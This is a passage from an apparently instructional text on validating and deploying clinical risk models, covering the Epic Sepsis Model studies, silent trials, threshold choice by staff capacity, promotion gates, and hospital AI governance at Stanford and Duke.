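The same calculation can compare thresholds. The higher threshold considered earlier gave 120 true and 392 false alerts. If staff still accept nine unnecessary visits per useful one, p stays at 0.10 and the net benefit rises to 0.008. It rises because only 40 of the 628 patients between the two thresholds (6%) deteriorated, which is below the 10% at which a visit is worthwhile. This also suggests poor calibration, since the model gave those patients risks of at least 10%. If staff would accept 19 unnecessary visits per useful one, p would be 0.05 and the lower threshold would be slightly better (0.011, against 0.010). Because staff rarely agree on how many unnecessary visits are acceptable, evaluators often plot net benefit over a range of values of p, in a graph called a decision curve.

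### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, when a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what it described as the first independent validation. Epic had trained the model, a logistic regression, on about 405,000 encounters from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

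The Michigan team compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalizations, counting each once. Of these, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6 out of 100, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. The system flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis.

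Staff who assessed each patient only at the first alert would need to see about eight patients to find one case of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis that develops within the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

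Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

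Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before release. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. The company also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

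Epic is right that a higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Finding the 183 patients could have been a real benefit, though staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalizations to find each one.

### Scores from before treatment

Even an AUROC of 0.63 may overstate how useful the model was, because clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the criteria. The team took each hospitalization's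 highest score up to one of three cutoffs:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance. One of its features was antibiotic treatment, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, as Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, noted in the University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The release also contains a common misreading of AUROC, taking 0.87 to mean that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. At the hospital's threshold, 84% of the patients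 the model had flagged by the time of discharge did not have sepsis.

Part of the drop occurs because earlier predictions are harder. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Reliance on clinicians' actions therefore probably explains some of the drop in Epic's model, but not all of it.

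### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient boosting and the Sepsis-3 criteria, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of the model on live data at four health systems, where clinicians saw only version 2's alerts. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, and version 2's from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 2 still reached 0.80 to 0.90 on scores from before clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, so it seems to have largely overcome version 1's main weakness.

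The alerts could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count toward a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate. A silent trial avoids this problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports one at Mass General Brigham that used a locally trained version of the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates silent scores from the standard version, without local training, at Tufts Medicine. The table gives results per encounter (one emergency visit or hospital stay) under versions of the Sepsis-3 definition.

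| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

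At each of the first four sites, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

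The high AUROCs partly reflect which patients the studies included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same scores, it was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition.

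Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower for scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. This is true for scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics, but the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. A measure that combines PPV and sensitivity rose in the same analysis, which suggests that it covered a different mix of patients, so the drop in AUROC is hard to interpret.

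The Mass General Brigham trial also shows why a good AUROC is not enough. At a threshold of 9, the system would have flagged 21% of encounters, and about eight of every nine alerts would have been false. When the team treated the score as a percentage risk, predictions differed from observed rates by five percentage points on average, although only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. The decision curve showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where staff would accept many unnecessary checks for each case they found.

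### Counting patients or counting predictions

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high for three hours could set off 12 false alerts. An analysis that counts each patient once would record these as one error.

Tuttle and colleagues analyzed the same hospitalizations in two ways, by patient and by prediction. In the analysis by patient, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. In the analysis by prediction, every hour they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

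Many hospitals mute an alert for a while after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alerts caused later alerts, which would have come closer to the onset of sepsis, to be muted.

The four-site study found a smaller difference. Its AUROCs by prediction were 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, with 21 to 35 alerts per case. The lower Tufts figure may partly reflect the method, which averaged accuracy calculated separately for each hour of the stay. Because 72% of cases began in the first 12 hours, the later hours contained few. Both studies found many more false alerts when they counted predictions rather than patients. Results by patient are suitable for planning a daily watch list, but a hospital that plans to page a nurse at each alert needs results by prediction.

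### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Models have failed at new hospitals since the field began. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) reports that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, did poorly on data from elsewhere. The paper distinguishes failures caused by faults in development, which careful work can reduce, from those caused by real differences between hospitals.

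Faults in development include overfitting, label leakage, mismatched definitions, and using a model for the wrong question. Two hospitals may use different LOINC codes for equivalent blood tests, for example, and Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. In an example of the last fault, researchers in 1997 trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care, hoping to identify those who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care, but they would have been in greater danger at home.

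Even a model without such faults can lose accuracy, because hospitals treat different patients and record their care differently. Suppose one laboratory runs a test at weekends only in emergencies. A model trained there can learn that a weekend result is a bad sign, which would be false at a hospital that runs the test every day. The model cannot distinguish this pattern from a biological one. Developers could remove every pattern that varies between hospitals, but Lasko and colleagues warn that this might leave too little information for good predictions.

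The sepsis studies fit this account. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Version 2 was less accurate at Michigan and Oregon, whose patients came only from large referral hospitals, than at the two systems with community or safety-net hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay than when patients arrive with it. They studied only four health systems, so they could not separate this effect from other differences between the sites.

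Lasko and colleagues argue that real differences probably cause many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured how many.

### Is local accuracy enough?

If hospitals differ this much, it may be unreasonable to expect a model to work everywhere. A hospital only needs one that works for its own patients. Epic took a similar position in 2026, after *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 for version 1. The company told TechTarget that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own data.

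In one study in the review, AUROCs at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average of 0.65 would have misled staff at hospitals near either end of that range. This supports local testing, and Patel and colleagues also recommend local validation before release.

Whether local training explains the improvement in version 2 is less clear. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had trained the model on their own data, so the study can't compare results with and without local training. At Tufts, version 2 reached 0.86 without local training, within the range of the locally trained versions. The hospitals are different, but this suggests that much of the improvement came from the new model and label.

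Local testing also requires skilled staff. An editorial published with the 2021 study said that health systems must support data scientists for this work, but a small hospital may be unable to afford them. A good local result may also depend on local practices, so it can become outdated when, for example, the laboratory changes its schedule. Good results elsewhere cannot replace a silent trial at the hospital that plans to use the model, but external studies can help hospitals decide which models to test locally. An AUROC of 0.63 at one large hospital would have been a good reason for others to check version 1 before using it.

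### Testing subgroups

A model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for some groups of patients. Collins and colleagues advise developers to decide at the start which groups to check, based on known inequalities in disease, diagnosis or treatment. Evaluators then calculate accuracy for each group, ideally including calibration and the error rates at the hospital's threshold.

The Tufts results show why AUROC alone is insufficient here too. Among patients under 34, AUROC was 0.87, about the same as for the whole cohort. Yet at the threshold of 25, sensitivity was 35% in this group and 67% in patients over 69. The model ranked young patients well, but most of those who had sepsis scored too low to trigger an alert. In older patients, the problem was false alerts, which the system raised for about a third of those without sepsis.

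Such tests are less precise when a group has few events. Only 54 of the 7,647 hospitalizations in the youngest group involved sepsis, so the 95% confidence interval for that 35% runs from roughly 24% to 49%, which is still clearly below the figure for older patients. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 63% for White patients. With 77 cases among Black patients, the interval for their sensitivity runs from roughly 49% to 70%, so the study could not rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

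Very small groups can also produce misleading intervals. At Mass General Brigham, one of 1,397 obstetric admissions met the CDC definition of sepsis. The AUROC for this group was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The team calculated this narrow interval by resampling the same patients, so it does not reflect how the model might score a second woman with sepsis. Evaluators should report the number of events beside every subgroup result. They can also combine data from several hospitals or years, although this may hide a problem at one hospital.

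A model can test as equally accurate across patient groups and still be unfair. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the Sepsis-3 label will miss those cases too, and the test will count the model's low scores for them as correct.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is one of two guidelines that help readers judge a validation study. It is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. The items include where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, chose the sample size, handled missing values and addressed fairness, and how accurate the model was. A paper can follow the whole checklist and still describe a poor model. For example, studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues both followed TRIPOD+AI and reported large numbers of false alerts.

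PROBAST+AI (2025) is for assessing completed studies. It has separate parts for model development and model evaluation, each covering the participants and data sources, the features, the outcome and the analysis. For example, an assessor would check whether the features were available at the prediction time and whether the study had enough events. The assessor then judges how likely the study's methods are to have distorted its results, and whether the results apply to the reader's own patients.

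Meeting either guideline does not certify a model as safe. Patel and colleagues used the original PROBAST, which predates the AI version, and found no significant risk of bias in the three studies of version 1 that they combined. That rating makes the studies' evidence of poor accuracy more credible.

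## Promoting a model to production

Promotion works as a series of gates, at each of which someone can stop a model version or send it back. Hospitals divide the work differently, but for the hourly deterioration score the gates might look like this:

| Gate | Evidence required | Who decides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered candidate | Complete registry entry, accuracy on past data, a named clinical owner | Head of data science | Nobody can reproduce the model, or nobody will act on the score |
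| Technical tests | Matching features, load and failure tests, access list, rehearsed rollback | Engineers who run the live systems | An unexplained mismatch or a failed rollback |
| Silent trial | Accuracy and alert numbers on live data | Clinical team and data scientists | Results below limits set in advance |
| Clinical approval | Trial results, threshold, plans for response and monitoring | Oversight committee | Too few staff to respond, or poor accuracy in one group of patients |
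| Limited release | Response times, staff reports, any harm | Ward managers and the committee | Unanswered alerts or harm to patients |
| Full release | Results of the limited release, trained staff on every ward | Hospital leadership | Unsolved problems from the limited release |

The team should write down its limits for the silent trial before the trial starts, because people who have spent a year working on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result.

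The clinical owner is important from the first gate. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that every project at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) needs a clinician who will give it time and make sure that colleagues are willing to use the predictions. The hospital at first asked clinicians to describe their projects on a form, but many knew too little about machine learning to complete it, so a data scientist now fills it in with them.

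### Technical tests

Yan and colleagues run unit, integration and validation tests before a model goes live. For the deterioration score, a unit test could check that the code treats a 13-hour-old heart rate as missing. An integration test could follow an invented patient's data from the EHR to the nurse's screen. A validation test could compare the displayed scores of 50 patients with scores that the developers calculated separately. This test would catch the dropped decimal places that Kaiser Permanente's staff found.

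Engineers also need to check that live features match development features. They can save the live feature values for 1,000 hourly scores, wait until the same data reach the research warehouse, and recompute every feature with the development code. A perfect match is unrealistic, as the Michigan infection model showed, so it is more useful to count how many of the 1,000 scores cross the threshold when warehouse values replace the live ones, and then find the features responsible.

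A load test shows whether the system can handle busy periods. The deterioration program requests data on every ward patient at once, so engineers might run it with twice the usual number of patients. They would check that the scores arrive within a few minutes and that the EHR does not slow down for other users.

In a failure test, engineers break something on purpose, for example by disconnecting the laboratory feed. If the program replaces missing creatinine results with an average, patients with failing kidneys will look healthier, and no error message will appear. The screen should instead show that there is no current score. Staff will probably see this message eventually, given the outages during the Michigan trial.

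Access control should let the prediction program read the vital signs it needs but not change drug orders. It should also prevent a developer from switching the live version in the registry without a second person's approval. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues had to register DEPLOYR in the EHR vendor's app marketplace to obtain credentials, and they kept patient data within the hospital's internal network.

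Finally, the engineers rehearse a rollback. In a test copy of the system, they install the new version, restore the old one, and time the process. They also have to restore the old threshold, because the same threshold can produce far more or fewer alerts with a different model. A hospital's first model has no earlier version to restore, so the staff rehearse working without the model. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) also allows for returning a faulty model to silent running, which would let engineers study the fault while nobody acts on the scores.

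### How long a silent trial should last

The length of a silent trial usually depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. Yan and colleagues base the length on the outcome rate and the prediction horizon, which gives roughly:

days = events needed / (event rate × admissions per day) + prediction horizon + recording delay

Suppose the hospital wants to observe 100 deteriorations at an event rate of 2%. It needs 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 completed admissions, which takes six months at 10,000 admissions a year. The table compares this with two other outcomes at the same hospital. It uses invented event rates and ignores the recording delay, which is the time an outcome takes to appear in the data.

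| Outcome | Event rate | Days to enroll patients | Days to wait for outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration within 24 hours | 2% | 183 | 1 | 6 months |
| Readmission within 30 days | 15% | 24 | 30 | 8 weeks |
| Death within six months | 5% | 73 | 183 | 8 months |

A hospital can get a usable but not very precise estimate of a model's sensitivity from 100 events. If the model detects 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If there are only 25 events and it detects 20, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%, and the hospital could hardly tell whether the model is good.

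Collecting enough events takes much longer for subgroups. For a group that makes up a tenth of admissions and has the same event rate, the hospital would need five years to observe 100 events.

DEPLOYR's silent trial needed only five weeks because its 12 models predicted common events whose outcomes were soon known. Even the rarest, an abnormal potassium result, occurred in 8% of live orders, and laboratories usually report such results the same day.

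### What a silent trial can find

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care plans its silent trials. Evaluators check that the model processes its inputs correctly and that the inputs and predictions resemble those from past data. They also look for changes in either during the trial. Corbin and colleagues add that a trial can expose a badly chosen cohort, such as one that developers selected using information not known until discharge.

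*The silent trial* describes an imaging model meant to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the balance between obstructed left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate silent trial data sets.

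Without the trial, clinicians would have received useless predictions from a model with excellent test results. A model that reads EHR data could fail in a similar way if, for example, the laboratory changed its units. The team also learned that patients did not know how the model would be used in their care, and took this into account when designing the display.

Most losses are smaller than this, so the hospital has to decide whether the model is still good enough. Corbin and colleagues recommend that, whenever possible, hospitals base the final decision on the silent trial's results rather than on results from stored data.

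A silent trial cannot show whether a model improves care, because nobody acts on its scores. Suppose the deterioration score correctly flags 160 patients. Nurses may already have been treating most of them, and an earlier visit might not have helped some of the others. The trial also cannot show whether nurses would respond to the alerts or start ignoring them after a week. Evaluators can count how many alerts came before staff acted, which shows how often the model could have helped. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a way to select a model safely before a randomized trial measures its effect on patients.

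Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. A review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health* found that published trials varied widely in their methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials measured accuracy in ways that were not clinically useful, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, leads a project to write the first formal guidelines and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

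*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London et al., 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial, so a search for one term will miss some studies. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa et al., 2026), a broader review, found only 18 studies that evaluated clinical AI after development, and silent trials were one of the five types. The review excluded hospitals' unpublished reports and vendors' documents, so hospitals may well run many more silent trials than have been published.

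### Setting the threshold by staff capacity

The silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would have received at each threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, a threshold of 10% produced 1,140 alerts, of which 160 were true, and a higher threshold produced 512, of which 120 were true.

Suppose these are a year's admissions and the nurses can make two extra visits a day, or 730 a year. At the lower threshold they can answer only 64% of the alerts. If they cannot tell which alerts are true, they will reach about 102 deteriorating patients. At the higher threshold they can answer all the alerts and reach 120, so the higher threshold helps more patients despite its lower sensitivity.

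This calculation assumes that every day is average. With an average of 1.4 alerts a day, about one day in six will have three or more if alerts arrive independently, so the real advantage would be smaller. The nurses could also use the lower threshold and visit the patients with the highest scores first, but this is hard to do when alerts arrive one at a time. Callahan and colleagues study such questions with APLUS, a simulation program that combines the model's accuracy, the staff's capacity, and the benefits and costs of each outcome.

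Yan and colleagues give clinicians a table of alert counts and accuracy and let them choose the threshold. In their hypothetical example, 205 of 930 cases over ten months had the outcome.

| Aim of the threshold | Alerts per month | Cases found | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alerts per true case | 7 | 39 (19%) | 54% |
| Best balance of sensitivity and specificity | 49 | 154 (75%) | 31% |
| Three alerts per true case | 52 | 162 (79%) | 31% |

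If palliative care specialists were scarce and every alert led to a visit from one, the clinicians might choose seven alerts a month, although this would miss 166 cases. Alternatively, the ward team could review 49 alerts a month and call a specialist for only some of the patients. This would find far more cases but move much of the work to the ward team, who should therefore have a say in the choice.

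### Clinical approval

Before a model enters production, a committee decides whether the hospital should use it, which is a separate question from whether it works. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists items for such a committee to approve, including the intended use, the eligible patients, any prohibited uses, the data the model depends on, and the clinical owner. The committee should also approve the monitoring measures, the route for reporting incidents, and the procedure for updates. The hospital should keep its own record of the version in use, even when a vendor supplies the model.

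The committee also looks at results for subgroups. SickKids compares accuracy by sex, age, language and neighborhood income, among other measures, but cannot compare it by race or ethnicity because its EHR does not record them. If the model does badly for one group, Yan and colleagues may train a separate model or use a different threshold for that group. They caution that a model often cannot meet every definition of fairness, so the clinicians have to choose which ones matter most for each use.

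Software can make part of the decision to promote a model. *AEGIS* describes a system that compares each new version with minimum performance values and a fixed reference, then chooses approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a test on sepsis, one version received conditional approval because of drift between sites. The next version went to clinical review because it performed worse than the reference. Such rules are quick and consistent, but they do not cover whether a ward has a nurse free to answer the alerts.

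### Limited release

Software companies often start a release by sending a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version. They compare its error rates and response times with those of the old version, then gradually increase the share. This method, called a canary release, works well for websites because thousands of visitors can reveal a fault within minutes.

A canary release that sends 5% of requests to the new model works less well for a deterioration score. If the system chose the version separately for each request, almost every patient with a four-day stay would get scores from both versions, with about five of the 96 hourly scores coming from the new model. The score could jump from 6% to 14% and back while the patient's condition stayed the same. Engineers can avoid this by assigning whole patients to a version, but 5% of 10,000 annual admissions would include only about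 ten deteriorations. A canary release can therefore catch crashes and delays, but a silent trial on all patients is a much better test of accuracy.

Hospitals more often limit a release by place, or assign patients or wards at random.

| Method | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| By ward | Trainers can support a small group of staff | Patients lose the alerts when they move to another ward |
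| By site | Staff across the hospital follow one procedure | A fault affects a whole hospital, whose patients may be unusual |
| Random assignment | The hospital can measure the effect on care | Harder to organize, and staff may treat some patients with alerts and others without |
| Small share of traffic | Engineers find technical faults quickly | Too few events to judge accuracy or outcomes |

When a hospital releases a model ward by ward, it usually starts where staff are keenest, so the results may overstate the model's benefit. Comparing outcomes with the previous year can also mislead, because a milder flu season could explain why fewer patients deteriorated. Random assignment avoids both problems. Stanford calls the stage when staff see the scores and act on them a "loud" deployment, and Callahan and colleagues suggest randomizing it where the hospital needs strong evidence. DEPLOYR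 can randomize whether it shows a prediction.

A hospital could combine these methods by running the model on one ward for two weeks to find practical problems, then randomizing the order in which the other wards start using it. If alerts go unanswered or a patient comes to harm, the committee can stop the rollout after the first ward.

### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford Health Care requires a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable AI models") for every AI system proposed for deployment. The assessment begins well before the technical tests and can start before the model exists. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into daily work costs over $200,000, so rejecting a weak proposal early can save a lot of money.

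The assessment has three stages. The first covers the problem, the simulated benefit, the finances and the ethics, partly through interviews with clinicians, developers and patient representatives. The second covers the model, the computer systems and the people who will own it, including someone responsible for the budget. The third covers plans for the silent and loud deployments, the monitoring, and the conditions for updating or retiring the model. Stanford's data science team makes a recommendation after each stage, and an executive committee reviews the reports monthly.

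By early 2024, the team had completed the first stage for six proposals. Two moved on to planning and implementation.

| Proposal | Patients affected per year | Financially self-sustaining? | Moved on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
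| Screening for heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | 2,700 | No | No |

The heart attack model would have affected too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer model required full-time nurses to contact patients, which was too expensive for the few patients it covered. For the sepsis model, the projected cost of missed cases was high compared with the benefit of the cases found, so it would have needed outside funding. An AUROC would not have revealed the first two problems.

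The ethical reviews also raised concerns that an accuracy test would miss. The artery screening was meant partly to find missed cases among non-White and female patients, but most of the patients it would reach were White. The billing tool could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. Both proposals went ahead despite these concerns. The committee favored projects whose ethical effects Stanford could monitor or reduce by changing how staff used the model.

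The team can complete one assessment stage a month and hopes to bring three to five projects into use each year. It works on two assessments at a time, which by Little's law (projects in progress = completion rate × time per project) implies about two months for each. Many hospitals lack the data scientists, ethicists and financial analysts needed for these assessments. The six proposals are also too few to show whether FURM leads to the right choice of projects, especially as the team had completed all three stages for only one.

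### Duke's ABCDS oversight

Under Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight program, anyone with an algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke must register it, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers both machine learning models and formulas that clinicians have agreed on, which many hospitals might not think of as AI.

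Duke Health describes checkpoints at design, selection or development, testing, demonstration and deployment. During development, reviewers examine the model's accuracy on past data, including internal and external validation. A silent evaluation on live data follows, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists two committee leaders, a vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology department. The chairs of the regulation, evaluation and implementation groups also sit on the committee.

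*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos et al., 2022) reports that the program was managing 52 models about a year and a half after it began. Models enter the program before they reach live use, so 52 is not the number that passed. By April 2025, Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products, according to *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025). Eric Poon, who co-leads the committee, told Wicklund that Duke does not ask for "a mountain of evidence up front" and expects some products to fail.

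Stanford does more work before it commits money, while Duke lets more projects start and relies on later checkpoints to stop the bad ones. Duke's approach loses less time on paperwork, but it is safe only if the committee actually stops projects, and neither 52 nor 80 measures how often it does. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports such a count for another large health system, with ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications.

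## Turning a risk score into better care

Suppose the deterioration score has passed its silent trial and now runs on every ward. Even an accurate score helps a patient only if it arrives before staff have noticed the problem themselves. Someone then has to see it, believe it and act on it, and the action has to benefit the patient.

The losses multiply, as the table shows for the 200 deteriorating patients from the earlier example. The model's sensitivity is the same as in that example, and the other percentages are invented.

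| Step | Share who pass | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 80% | 160 |
| The alert arrives before staff have acted | 60% | 96 |
| Someone sees it in time | 80% | 77 |
| That person believes it and acts | 70% | 54 |
| The action prevents intensive care or death | 20% | 11 |

This hospital would prevent more bad outcomes by improving how staff respond to alerts than by improving the model. It currently prevents 11 of 200. If developers raised the model's sensitivity to 90%, the hospital would prevent about 12. If staff instead acted on 90% of the alerts they saw, up from 70%, it would prevent about 14.

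### How each step can fail

In the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, scores often rose too late, after doctors had begun treatment. An alert can also come too early. The nurse may find a patient who looks well, with nothing yet to treat, and take the next alert less seriously.

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026. Some of the other alerts may still have had an effect, since a nurse can check a patient without acknowledging the alert.

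Staff may also see an alert but not believe it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites an evaluation of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs. Nurses largely ignored the score, clinicians complained of too many alerts, and deaths and intensive care admissions did not change.

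Even when a nurse believes the alert, the nurse needs time to respond and the doctor needs a treatment that works. Some patients have a condition that no treatment will help, and others do not want intensive care. A conversation about palliative care may be the best response for these patients, but a study that counts only deaths will not measure its value.

### Four ways to deliver a score

| Method | Who responds first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
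|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | The patient's own nurse or doctor | Hard to overlook | Staff learn to dismiss it |
| Ranked list | Whoever opens the list | Interrupts nobody, and puts the sickest first | Nobody may open it on a busy shift |
| Remote nurse review | A nurse elsewhere, who reads the chart first | Ward staff receive fewer, better-checked calls | Needs extra nurses day and night |
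| Automatic call to a response team | Critical care staff | Does not rely on a busy ward nurse to call for help | False alerts take the team away from other patients |

Interruptive alerts are the most likely to cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention as unhelpful alerts accumulate, so hospitals try to limit them. At Duke, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, a program recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is above a threshold. It then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. However, a similar mute made the sepsis alerts less accurate in the Tufts simulation.

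The wording of an alert may also matter. A conference handout from the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine shows a phone message that gives the patient's risk as 1 in 5 over the next 6 to 18 hours. The message goes to both the nurse and the doctors, with a request that they talk to each other, and appears only the first time the model flags the patient in a 24-hour period. A nurse who reads "1 in 5" should expect most such patients to stay well, and so is less likely to conclude from a false alarm that the model is broken.

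Another approach is to check patients twice before alerting anyone. *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* (2026) proposes a two-stage system for predicting deaths among patients admitted from the emergency department. Usually fewer than 5% of these patients die in the hospital, so even a good model has a low positive predictive value (PPV).

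Kaiser Permanente tried a less intrusive display before it chose remote review. Two pilot hospitals showed clinicians the scores from its Advance Alert Monitor on EHR dashboards, updated every six hours. For the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff and had specially trained nurses watch them from another location. When a score reached the threshold, this happened:

1. The remote nurse read the patient's chart and decided whether to call the hospital.
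2. A rapid-response nurse at the hospital assessed the patient and contacted the doctor.
3. The doctor could start treatment, move the patient to intensive care, ask for a palliative care consultation, or combine these.
4. The remote nurse followed the patient's progress and checked that staff had completed the agreed steps.

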